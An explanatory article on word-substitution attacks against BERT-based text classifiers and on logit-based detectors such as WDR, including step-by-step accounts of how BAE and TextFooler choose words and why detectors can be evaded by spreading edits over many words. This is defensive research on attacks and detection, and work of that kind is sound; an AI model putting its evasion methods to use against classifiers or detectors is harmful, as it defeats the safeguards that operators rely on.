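# How detectors of adversarial text can prompt attacks that spread their effect over many words

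## Adversarial text, attacks and detectors: the basic terms

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. An attacker can often make the classifier err by replacing a few words with near-synonyms, and researchers have published many methods for finding the right words to replace. Others have built detectors, which label each incoming text as adversarial or ordinary. Some detectors look for words with a suspiciously large effect on the classifier's output. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) presented one of these, Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, and warned that defences like theirs could lead to attacks that do not depend on a few words. Such an attack would have to spread its effect over many small, inconspicuous changes and still make the classifier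 err.

### Logits, probabilities and margins

For every class, the classifier computes a raw score called a logit. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of class $y$. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes:

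$$m_y = z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k$$

If the margin of a class is positive, the classifier predicts that class. If the margin is zero, two classes tie, and the text lies on the decision boundary.

Mosca and colleagues give the example of a film review that calls the film "the worst trash I have ever seen". Their classifier gave it a logit of 3.44 for "negative" and −3.46 for "positive", so the margin of "negative" was 6.90, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9%. An attack then replaced some words, including "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly". The logits became −1.85 for "negative" and 2.17 for "positive", so the margin of "negative" fell to −4.02 and the probability of "positive" rose to 98%.

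With two classes, the probability depends on the margin alone, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, and this curve is very flat at its ends. When the margin drops from 7 to 5, the probability falls only from 99.9% to 99.3%. A word that causes such a drop is much easier to spot in the logits than in the probabilities, which is one reason to build a detector on logits.

### What makes a text adversarial

The usual formal definition has two conditions. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write it for a classifier $F$, a text $X$ and an altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$:

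$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

An adversarial text is an altered version of an original text that changes the classifier's prediction while the similarity between the two texts stays at or above a threshold $\epsilon$. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, add that the classifier must have classified the original correctly, since otherwise the attacker has achieved nothing.

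An adversarial text should still mean the same thing to a human reader as the original. An attack program can't ask a human at every step, so it uses a sentence encoder to turn each text into a long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists as a similarity score. This score is a rough substitute for human judgement. A reader of "the tough trash I have ever seen" still understands that the reviewer hated the film, but nobody would write that sentence. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) surveyed these attacks in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* and judged that automatic measures of similarity were not yet close to human judgement.

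The definition does not limit how far the margin of the true class can fall below zero. It also allows any number of words to contribute to the drop, as long as the similarity score stays high enough.

Much of the theory of adversarial examples comes from work on images, where attacks normally spread their effect over many pixels. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each one by a tiny amount. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a common rule that no pixel may change by more than a small $\epsilon$. An attacker who can compute the gradient of the classifier's error knows which way to change each pixel to increase that error, and thousands of invisible changes then add up to a wrong prediction.

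Text is discrete, so it cannot be changed by tiny amounts as an image can. No word lies 1% of the way from "worst" to "tough". The smallest possible edit is a whole character or word, and a reader can see it. Mosca and colleagues note that the standard gradient methods for images are of no use on text for this reason. Gradients can still help an attacker guess which word to replace, but the attacker then has to choose an actual word and run the classifier again to see the effect.

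### Levels of attack and kinds of access

Researchers sort text attacks by the size of the unit they change. Character-level attacks make changes inside words. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) lists deleted and swapped letters, simulated keyboard typos, invisible characters, and look-alike characters from elsewhere in Unicode. Word-level attacks insert, replace or remove words. Sentence-level attacks directly rewrite the sentence, according to *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025).

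Most work on detectors, including WDR, deals with word-level attacks. Spell-checkers already catch many character-level attacks. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes sentence-level attacks because they rarely succeed and preserve meaning poorly. That judgement rests on attacks from 2019 and 2021 and may no longer hold, since current language models paraphrase far better than the tools of those years.

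The other common distinction is how much the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send in texts and see the outputs. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) adds a grey-box case, in which the attacker has partial knowledge. Carlini and colleagues point out that black-box access also comes in degrees. The attacker may get the full set of probabilities or only the predicted class, and may have many queries or few. In Jin and colleagues' paper, the black-box attacker sees predictions and confidence scores, and can therefore measure a word's importance by deleting it, querying again and noting how much the output changed.

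The same terms apply to detectors. Some detectors need the gradients or internal features of the victim classifier, the model under attack. A company that rents its classifier through a commercial interface cannot supply these. The detector WDR needs only the classifier's output scores, but it has to query the classifier once for every word in the text.

### Masked language models

A masked language model is a neural network trained to fill in blanks. The best known is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google. They took about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaced most of these with a special mask token, and trained the network to predict the originals from the context on both sides. This training needs no labelled data. To get a classifier, one adds an output layer that produces a logit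 for each class and trains the whole network a little further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning.

Given "The film was ___ from start to finish", a masked language model may rank "great" and "boring" equally high because both fit the context, even though swapping one for the other changes the meaning. An attack that takes its replacement words from such a model, as BERT-based Adversarial Examples (BAE) does, therefore needs a separate similarity check to help preserve the meaning.

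Attacks, victim classifiers and detectors all use models of this kind. In many experiments the victim classifier is a fine-tuned BERT or its smaller relative DistilBERT. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that masks words of a suspicious text, fills the gaps with a masked language model, and checks whether the classifier changes its prediction.

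### Two kinds of defence, two kinds of test

One way to defend a classifier is to make it robust, so that it classifies even adversarial examples correctly. The standard method is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. It takes a lot of computation and often lowers accuracy on ordinary texts.

Detection leaves the classifier as it is. The detector outputs 1 for "adversarial" or 0 for "ordinary", and the operator decides what to do with the flagged texts. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) mentions two options, ignoring the text or passing it to a human. Yoo and colleagues argue that discarding a text can be better than classifying it correctly. A company that counts reviews to learn what its customers think gains nothing from correctly labelling a review that an attacker planted. Every detector also raises false alarms by flagging some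 ordinary texts.

A detector's score depends heavily on the attacker it is tested against. *RAID* (2020), a paper on detectors for neural networks, calls an adversary static if they do not know that a detector exists and run existing attacks. An adaptive adversary knows about the detector and designs the attack to get past it. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against static attacks necessary but of very limited use. Existing attacks were tuned against earlier defences, and there is a good chance that they work badly against a new one for reasons an attacker could easily fix. They advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, ask what attack could defeat it, and then build that attack.

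Testing a detector on varied attacks does not show how well it handles attacks adapted to evade it. Mosca and colleagues trained WDR on one attack and tested it on three others, and they also varied the datasets and victim classifiers. This shows that WDR has not merely learned the patterns of one attack. But all four attacks are older than WDR, and none was designed to evade it, so these are static tests. Mosca and colleagues name adaptive attacks as a priority for future work.

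The effect of adapting an attack to a defence varies between defences and can be very large. In the related field of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks but let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

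### How to read a detector's scores

Suppose a test set has 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 ordinary texts, and a detector flags 966 of the first and 100 of the second.

Recall is the share of adversarial texts that the detector catches, here 96.6%. "True positive rate" is another name for the same thing. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary texts that it flags by mistake, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are adversarial, 966 out of 1,066, or 90.6%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

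$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.906 \times 0.966}{0.906 + 0.966} \approx 0.935$$

These are realistic figures. Yoo and colleagues report a recall of 96.6% and an F1 of 93.5 for their own detector on film reviews altered by TextFooler, the synonym-swapping attack from Jin and colleagues' paper. (Their written definition of the true positive rate actually describes precision, but the numbers only make sense as recall.)

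Most detectors output a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a text counts as adversarial. A lower threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. When Mosca and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.5 to 0.15, the true positive rate rose from 95.2% to 98.4% and the false positive rate from 10.5% to 17.7%. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate, usually at 10%, and report the true positive rate so that detectors can be compared fairly.

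The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial text higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Papers often multiply it by 100. AUC and the true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate can rank detectors differently. In one of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, on news items altered by a stricter variant of TextFooler, WDR has a higher AUC than a gradient-based detector called GradMask (96.3 against 93.7), but GradMask catches more of the attacks at a 10% false positive rate (99.0% against 94.1%).

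F1 and precision also depend on how common attacks are. Mosca and colleagues, like many others, test on sets that are half adversarial. If only 1 text in 100 were adversarial, the detector from the example above would catch about 97 of the 100 attacks in 10,000 texts, but it would also flag 990 non-adversarial texts. Its precision would drop to 9% and its F1 to about 16%.

### The recurring datasets

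Most of the experiments draw on the same five collections of English text. The lengths below are averages from Jin and colleagues and medians from Yoo and colleagues.

| Dataset | Texts and classes | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | film reviews, positive or negative | average 215, median 161 |
| Yelp | reviews from the site Yelp, mostly of restaurants, positive or negative | average 152, median 152 |
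| AG News | news items on four topics (world, sports, business, science and technology) | average 43, median 44 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | short film-review texts, positive or negative | average 20 |
| SST-2 | short film-review texts, positive or negative | median 16 |

Detectors do much worse on short texts. WDR, trained on IMDb reviews, reached an F1 of 92.1 on other IMDb reviews but only 74.1 on Rotten Tomatoes, with the same attack and the same type of classifier. Mosca and colleagues suggest that just a few words may decide the class of an unaltered short text, and that these words look like an attacker's replacements to the detector. Yoo and colleagues' detector uses the classifier's internal features instead of the effect of single words, but its AUC against TextFooler also fell, from 97.7 on IMDb to 87.7 on SST-2.

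Longer texts also give an attacker more words to change. A shift in the margin that must come from a few words in a 16-word sentence can be divided among dozens of words in a 200-word review.

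## How word-substitution attacks come to depend on a few words

Commonly used attack programs are not designed to divide the shift in this way. They search for a small set of replacements that changes the prediction and stop as soon as they find one. BAE is a good example to follow in detail because Mosca and colleagues named it in their warning and its search is almost the same as TextFooler's.

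### The search problem

If a text has $W$ words and each word has $T$ possible replacements, an attacker can choose among $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered texts. For 20 words with 50 replacements each, that is about $10^{34}$, too many to try, so every attack needs a shortcut. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared the usual shortcuts on the same classifiers with the same permitted replacements.

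TextFooler and BAE both use greedy search with word importance ranking. The attack estimates how much each word matters to the classifier, then works through the words starting with the most important. It keeps the most damaging replacement it finds for each word and never revisits an earlier choice, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text. Full greedy search instead tries every replacement at every position before each edit, so the number of queries grows with the square of the length. On Yelp reviews with a BERT classifier, full greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of texts and took about 810 queries per successful attack, while search with importance ranking succeeded on 33.7% and took about 190.

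### BAE step by step

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) assumes a black-box attacker who sees the classifier's probabilities. The simplest form of the attack works as follows on a text $X$ with true class $y$.

1. Delete each word in turn, query the classifier, and record how far the probability of the true class falls. This fall is the word's importance: $I_i = p_y(X) - p_y(X_{\setminus i})$, where $X_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$.
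2. Replace the most important word with a mask token.
3. Take the 50 words that BERT ranks as most likely to fill the gap.
4. Discard stop words such as "the", words of a different part of speech, and words that push the sentence similarity below 0.8. For sentiment classifiers, discard antonyms as well.
5. Try each remaining candidate on the classifier. If any of them changes the prediction, output the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the true class most, and go on to the next word in the ranking.

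The attack fails if it reaches the end of the ranking without changing the predicted class. BAE computes the ranking only once, on the original text.

Step 4 includes filters because a word that fits the gap can still change the meaning. The similarity filter was weaker than the figure of 0.8 suggests. Emails about this are quoted in the BAE code in TextAttack, a software library of text attacks. The original program compared only a window of 15 words around each edit, and it compared them with the version of the text just before that edit, so small shifts in meaning could add up. For texts shorter than the window, the threshold was 0.1, which let almost everything through.

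In one of Garg and Ramakrishnan's examples, BAE changed two words in the review "Our server was great and we had perfect service" to produce "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service", which the classifier labeled negative.

BAE has four modes. BAE-R replaces words. BAE-I inserts a new word to the left or right of an important word. BAE-R/I either replaces a word or inserts one at each position, and BAE-R+I replaces the word and then inserts another beside it. The TextAttack library's version offers only BAE-R.

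TextFooler differs mainly in where its candidates come from. Jin and colleagues use a fixed set of word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together, and take up to 50 synonyms whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. The candidates depend only on the word and not on the sentence around it, which is how "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". The embeddings were adjusted by counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart, so TextFooler is less likely than a language model to propose the opposite of a word. Roth and colleagues still judge that candidates from a language model are usually better, because they fit the context. However, these candidates are slower to produce, and the attacker cannot store them for reuse in other texts.

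The search itself is the same. TextAttack runs both attacks with one and the same routine, a greedy search that ranks words by deletion.

### BAE's results in 2020

Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked BERT classifiers on seven datasets. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy, in percent, on five of them. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Subj contains sentences to classify as subjective or objective, and TREC contains questions to classify by type.

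| Dataset | No attack | TextFooler | BAE-R | BAE-I | BAE-R/I | BAE-R+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.0 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| IMDb | 85.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 16.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.3 | 30.7 | 44.1 | 32.1 | 20.3 | 19.2 |
| Subj | 97.0 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
| TREC | 97.6 | 42.8 | 37.2 | 32.2 | 23.6 | 20.2 |

The fall from 95% to 12% on Yelp was striking at the time, but it comes from a very small test. The Yelp and IMDb sets used here each have 100 test sentences, averaging about 12 words for Yelp and 18 for IMDb, whereas other experiments use full reviews. The gap between 12% and TextFooler's 27% is therefore only 15 sentences. Most of the Yelp sentences were probably short enough to bypass the similarity filter.

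TextFooler did more damage to BERT than BAE-R, the version of BAE that only replaces words, on six of the seven datasets (all except TREC). Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that this is because the attacker's BERT and the victim classifier started from the same parameters. A word that the attacker's BERT predicts for a gap may therefore have little effect on the classifier. BAE-R beat TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons against two older types of neural network, which fits this explanation, but Garg and Ramakrishnan did not test it directly.

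Insertion made the biggest difference. On Rotten Tomatoes, BAE-R/I fooled BERT on 24.3% of the test texts where BAE-R had failed.

For three datasets, three annotators read 100 original texts each, mixed with their successful adversarial versions. They identified the right sentiment for 90–96% of the originals, 84–85% of the BAE-R texts, 79–84% of the BAE-R+I texts and 79–83% of the TextFooler texts. They also rated how natural each text seemed from 1 to 5. On one dataset, the originals averaged 4.26, BAE-R 3.91, BAE-R+I 3.71 and TextFooler 3.17. The adversarial texts therefore seemed less natural to the annotators, who did not recognize the original sentiment in more than one in seven of them. BAE-R+I had higher automatic similarity scores than BAE-R, but the annotators preferred BAE-R.

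### Which design choices concentrate the effect

Jin and colleagues wanted to change few words in order to preserve meaning. In their classification experiments, the share of changed words was strongly correlated with the similarity score ($r^2 = 0.94$). An attack that changes as few words as possible needs each change to have a large effect, and its designers have several ways to achieve this.

Word-substitution attacks can succeed with few edits by changing the most important words first. To test how much this order matters, Jin and colleagues replaced the importance ranking with a random order and kept the share of changed words the same. On Rotten Tomatoes, BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3% with the random order and 11.5% with the ranking. On AG News, the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%.

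Attacks can also come to depend on a few words by picking the edit that most lowers the probability of the true class. Yoo, Morris and colleagues' comparison helps separate the effect of this choice from that of the ranking. The figures below are for BERT on Yelp reviews with embedding-based synonyms, and cover only texts on which every search method succeeded.

| Search method | Words changed |
|---|---|
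| Random order, best replacement for each word | 8.2% |
| Order of importance by deletion, best replacement for each word | 6.9% |
| Full greedy search, largest drop anywhere in the text | 3.4% |
| Beam search, which keeps the eight best partial solutions | 3.2% |

Ranking words by deletion saves some edits compared with a random order, but full greedy search saves far more. Deleting a word shows how much the classifier relies on it, but not whether any permitted replacement would affect the classifier's output. An important word may have only synonyms that leave the output almost unchanged. One ranking method in the comparison multiplies a word's importance by the effect of its best replacement. Attacks using that ranking changed 4.4% of words, which closed most of the gap with full greedy search.

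The random order did much better here than in Jin and colleagues' experiment. It succeeded on 29.9% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 33.7% for the ranking by deletion. The main reason is probably that Yoo, Morris and colleagues let the search continue until it had tried every word, while Jin and colleagues limited it to changing a fixed share of the words. With enough edits, an attacker can often succeed without changing the most important words. But even the random-order attack chose the most damaging replacement for each word, so neither experiment shows how well an attack would work if it deliberately chose weak replacements.

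Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented the CLARE attack in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, developed at about the same time as BAE. Like BAE, CLARE fills masked gaps with a language model. It can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one. BAE ranks words by deletion, whereas CLARE first finds the best edit at every position and then ranks the edits by how much each lowers the probability of the true class. It applies them in that order until the prediction flips. Li and colleagues aimed for an adversarial example with the fewest possible modifications. On AG News, CLARE changed 6.1% of the words and succeeded on 79.1% of the texts, while TextFooler changed 23.3% and succeeded on 56.1%. On Yelp, CLARE changed 10.3% of the words and TextFooler 16.6%, with similar success rates.

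Attacks on short texts may change only a few words, but attacks on longer texts can change many more. In Jin and colleagues' tests on BERT, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words on Rotten Tomatoes, or about 3 words in a text of average length. It changed 6.1% on IMDb, or about 13 words, and 13.9% on Yelp, or about 21. These counts probably overstate how many words matter. TextFooler keeps a replacement even if it lowers the probability of the true class only slightly, so some of the 21 changes on Yelp may have had almost no effect.

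### Why the last edit is pivotal

The remaining design choice is to stop at the first flip, and its consequence follows from logic alone. Let $X_0$ be the original text, $X_j$ the text after $j$ edits, and $m(X_j)$ the margin of the true class. The attack checks the prediction after every edit and stops at edit $k$, when the classifier first gets the text wrong. Ties aside, this means

$$m(X_0), \ldots, m(X_{k-1}) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad m(X_k) < 0.$$

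Undoing the last edit turns $X_k$ back into $X_{k-1}$, which the classifier labeled correctly. The last edit is therefore pivotal in every successful attack of this kind, whether the attack changed 2 words or 20.

The earlier edits carry no such guarantee. If an attacker undoes an early edit and keeps the later ones, the result is a text that the program never tried. In many cases the earlier edits will be pivotal too, however. Suppose the effects of the edits simply add up, which is only roughly true of a real classifier. The margin starts at 5.0, and three edits lower it by 2.5, 1.5 and 1.6:

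$$5.0 \to 2.5 \to 1.0 \to -0.6$$

Undoing the first edit would bring the margin back to 1.9, undoing the second to 0.9, and undoing the third to 1.0. Any one of these restores the correct prediction, because each edit moved the margin by more than 0.6, the amount by which the attack overshot the decision boundary. Attacks that stop at the first flip tend to overshoot only slightly. Among the candidates that flip the prediction, BAE and TextFooler choose the one most similar to the original, regardless of how far it overshoots.

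A pivotal edit can still be small. If earlier edits have reduced the margin to 0.1, a drop of 0.3 is enough to flip the prediction. Stopping at the first flip makes the last edit necessary, while the preference for important words and large drops tends to make edits large.

The argument also relies on restoring the original word, which a detector cannot do because it has never seen the original text. It can only mask the suspicious word. In the review from the last section, masking "tough" removes the attacker's word but does not restore "worst". The classifier may return to "negative" because "trash" is still there, or it may not. If an attack stops at the first flip, masking one word is therefore likely, but not certain, to undo it. The argument does not apply to an attack that keeps editing after the first flip.

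### How often a single word is enough

An attack is most clearly concentrated when it changes a single word, since that word then accounts for the whole effect. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) ran three attacks on BERT classifiers and counted how often a successful attack changed only one word.

| Attack | AG News: success rate | AG News: successes that changed one word | Rotten Tomatoes: success rate | Rotten Tomatoes: successes that changed one word |
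|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |

On the short film reviews, about half of TextFooler's successes and two thirds of the other attacks' successes came from replacing one word. On the longer news items, most successes required replacing at least two words.

BAE's high shares need careful interpretation, because they count only successful attacks and BAE succeeded much less often than TextFooler or CLARE. It probably succeeded on the easiest texts, where changing a single word can be enough to change the classifier's label. Among all the news items that the classifier originally got right, BAE found a one-word attack for about 7%, TextFooler for 11% and CLARE for 33%. CLARE's figures are more informative, since it succeeded on most texts and still needed to change only one word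 in a large share of them.

Xu and colleagues also noticed that the same words kept coming up. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made the classifier take business news for technology news. They therefore measured the power of every word $w$ in the classifier's vocabulary. Its flip capability $\kappa(w)$ is the share of correctly classified texts whose prediction changes when $w$ takes the place of some word in the text. The robustness $\rho$ of a classifier is the share of all pairs of a text and a word for which no such position exists. It follows that

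$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. The exact calculation for one BERT classifier took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 hours for Rotten Tomatoes. On AG News, 95% of all words could flip at least 6.5% of the texts. On Rotten Tomatoes, the same share of words could flip at least 12.4%. These figures ignore whether the altered text keeps its meaning or is even readable, so they show how sensitive the classifier is and not how many usable attacks exist.

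Xu and colleagues built SP-Attack to produce usable attacks that change at most one word. It tries the 50 words with the highest estimated $\kappa$ in different positions in the text and picks the version that best combines similarity with fluency. Against BERT it succeeded on 82.7% of the AG News texts and 93.5% of the Rotten Tomatoes texts, about as many as CLARE, which could change any number of words. Human annotators found that 87% and 93% of the altered texts kept their original label, more than for CLARE or TextFooler. The attacker needs the classifier's gradients to estimate $\kappa$ quickly, although an insider could compute the list of words once and pass it on.

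Their defence, SP-Defense, retrains the classifier on texts in which one word has changed. Some of the replacements are random, and others are words that the gradients mark as harmful or words much more common in other classes. This cut SP-Attack's success rate against BERT from 82.7% to 33.7% on AG News, but only from 93.5% to 61.8% on Rotten Tomatoes. In 20 of 24 comparisons, retraining also lowered the success rates of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE when they could change several words.

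## How a logit-based detector finds influential words

If masking one word is likely to undo an attack, a detector can mask each word in turn and check whether the predicted class's score drops sharply. Mosca and colleagues built WDR on this idea.

### The score of a word

The classifier first reads the whole text $x$ and predicts a class $y^*$. WDR then swaps one word $x_i$ for the unknown token, a placeholder that the classifier normally uses for words outside its vocabulary, and runs the classifier again. The word's score is the margin that the predicted class still has:

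$$\mathrm{WDR}(x_i, f) = f(x \setminus x_i)_{y^*} - \max_{y \neq y^*} f(x \setminus x_i)_y$$

Here $f(x \setminus x_i)_y$ is the logit of class $y$ after the word $x_i$ is removed. A negative score means removing the word changes the prediction.

The score is the margin that remains, not the change in the margin, despite the "differential" in its name. It can be low because the word has a large effect or because the margin was already small.

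For the film review from the first section, Mosca and colleagues give these scores:

| Masked word | Original review: margin of "negative" | Attacked review: margin of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" (original), "tough" (attacked) | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" (original), "silly" (attacked) | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Masking "worst" halves the margin of the original review, but the prediction stays "negative" because "trash" and the rest of the review are still there. In the attacked review, masking either "tough" or "silly" restores the correct prediction. The attack had given the wrong class a large margin of 4.02, but masking "tough" shifts the margin by 7.66 and masking "silly" shifts it by 6.77.

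Masking the words that the attacker left alone also has a larger effect after the attack. Masking "absolutely" reduces the margin by 0.03 in the original review and by 3.23 in the attacked one. Masking "realized" reduces it by 0 and 1.59, respectively. The prediction depends more heavily on all four words after the attack.

### The attacker's test under a different label

BAE and TextFooler begin by deleting each word in turn and measuring the change in the classifier's probabilities. WDR runs a similar test, but it replaces each word with the unknown token and measures the change in logits. The larger difference is that WDR does not know the true class, so it has to measure each word's effect on the class the classifier predicts. For an adversarial text, that is the class the attack induced.

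Zhu and colleagues argue that this change of label severely weakens detectors that rank words by importance. This seems too strong for WDR. With two classes, one class's margin is the negative of the other's, so changing the label only reverses the sign. The measurements really differ because the attacker measured the original words to decide which to replace, while the detector measures the replacements. If the attack depends on those replacements, they should have large effects under the induced label, as "tough" and "silly" do. WDR was also one of the strongest detectors in Zhu and colleagues' own tests.

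### From scores to a verdict

WDR sorts the scores of all words in a text and adds zeros to the end of the list so that the lists for all texts have the same length. Mosca and colleagues say only that they sort by magnitude. But they find that negative values near the start of the list point to an attack, so the list most likely begins with the words whose removal hurts the prediction most.

Sorting the scores discards which word each score belonged to and where that word appeared. The detector therefore can't learn that "tough" is a suspicious word in film reviews. Its input is only the sorted scores, which have the same form for two topics or four, and for reviews or news. This is probably why one trained detector can work with several datasets and classifiers.

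To train the detector, Mosca and colleagues attacked DistilBERT on IMDb reviews with PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency), a greedy attack from 2019 that takes its synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. They computed the scores of 1,500 adversarial and 1,500 ordinary reviews and gave the labelled lists to XGBoost, a learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The detector has 29 trees, and each applies at most three tests in a row to the scores.

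The choice of XGBoost mattered little. Five other learning methods reached F1 scores between 90.4 and 92.0 on the same data, compared with 92.4 for XGBoost. Most of the useful information is evidently in the logit-based scores that these methods take as input.

### Results in 2022

Mosca and colleagues then tested the detector on other datasets, attacks and classifiers without retraining it. The table shows results with DistilBERT as the victim classifier. IGA is a genetic algorithm that mutates texts and keeps the mutations that most affect the output.

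| Dataset | Attack | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | PWWS (as in training) | 92.1 | 94.2 |
| IMDb | TextFooler | 94.2 | 97.3 |
| IMDb | IGA | 88.5 | 95.5 |
| IMDb | BAE | 88.0 | 96.3 |
| AG News | PWWS | 93.1 | 96.1 |
| AG News | BAE | 81.0 | 95.4 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 74.1 | 85.1 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 68.5 | 82.2 |

F1 on IMDb stayed at 92.4 when BERT replaced DistilBERT, but fell to about 84 with two older types of neural network. Mosca and colleagues also trained a second detector on 2,400 AG News texts, with similar results. Across both detectors, WDR had a higher F1 than FGWS, a baseline detector based on word frequencies, in 22 of 28 settings and a lower F1 in 5, all on texts altered by PWWS.

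WDR led FGWS by 9 points on average, but nearly three quarters of the total lead came from the six BAE settings, where FGWS did very badly. In the other 22 settings, WDR led by about 3 points on average.

On IMDb, WDR caught a slightly larger share of BAE's texts than of PWWS's, but its F1 was 4 points lower on BAE, so it must have raised more false alarms. F1 and recall together imply that it flagged about a fifth of the ordinary reviews in the BAE test, compared with about a tenth in the PWWS test. Both sets of ordinary reviews come from the same dataset, but they probably differ because each test pairs the adversarial texts with their own originals. BAE probably succeeds mainly on texts whose margins were small from the start, so these originals would also have low scores and look suspicious.

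### Why short texts cause false alarms

The same calculation for BAE on Rotten Tomatoes implies that WDR flagged roughly half of the ordinary texts. This fits Mosca and colleagues' suggestion that a few words may decide the class of a short text. If the detector masks the only word of praise in a one-sentence review, the review's margin can drop below zero, as it does when the detector masks an attacker's replacement.

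Recall suffers less, because masking the attacker's word still tends to bring back the original prediction.

The detector's weakness on Rotten Tomatoes doesn't seem to come mainly from its training on IMDb reviews, which are about ten times as long. The difference in length does mean that the sorted list of a 20-word text contains almost 200 zeros in places where the detector saw real scores during training. But the detector trained on AG News, whose texts are much closer in length to those of Rotten Tomatoes, reached an F1 of only 75.8 on Rotten Tomatoes with PWWS, hardly better than the 74.1 of the detector trained on IMDb. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) trained a separate WDR detector for each dataset and found the same weakness. These detectors raised false alarms for 23% to 45% of unaltered Rotten Tomatoes texts, depending on the victim classifier, compared with 11% to 15% of unaltered AG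 News texts.

### Later tests of WDR

Two later groups tested WDR and got very different results. Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked a BERT classifier with PWWS, BAE, TextFooler and a stricter variant of TextFooler. WDR's AUC was 95.8 to 97.2 on AG News, 95.3 to 96.8 on IMDb, and 96.6 to 97.5 on Yelp. On BAE's texts alone, the AUC was never below 95.7. At a false positive rate of 10%, WDR caught 91.4% to 100% of the adversarial texts.

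*RedHerring Attack* reports accuracy on test sets in which half the texts were adversarial examples made by PWWS. On AG News, WDR classified 92.3% to 94.0% of the texts correctly, which is in line with the other results. On Rotten Tomatoes with the classifier ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, it classified only 55.5% correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

Text length explains part of the gap, since Zhu and colleagues did not test on Rotten Tomatoes or SST-2. The choice of measure may explain a little more, because accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold, and a badly placed threshold can produce low accuracy even when the score is useful.

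But the results also differ where the conditions match. For PWWS attacks on DistilBERT with IMDb reviews, Mosca and colleagues' reported recall and false alarm rate imply an accuracy of about 92%, while *RedHerring Attack* reports 80.3%. The false alarm rate on unaltered reviews was about the same in both studies, so the detector in *RedHerring Attack* must have missed many more attacks, around 30% of them if the two test samples are comparable. Differences in the training data or the code could explain the gap.

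The quality of the victim classifier seems to matter as well. *RedHerring Attack* gives each classifier's accuracy on unaltered texts, and on three of the four datasets it puts the classifiers in exactly the same order as WDR's accuracy does. (RoBERTa is a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, and T5 is a text-generating model fine-tuned to output the label.)

| Dataset | Victim classifier | Classifier's accuracy | WDR's accuracy |
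|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | ALBERT | 84.8% | 55.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 85.4% | 60.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | T5 | 88.5% | 75.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 88.6% | 77.1% |
| IMDb | DistilBERT | 92.0% | 80.3% |
| IMDb | ALBERT | 93.5% | 84.9% |
| IMDb | RoBERTa | 95.1% | 88.2% |
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 55.7% | 64.0% |
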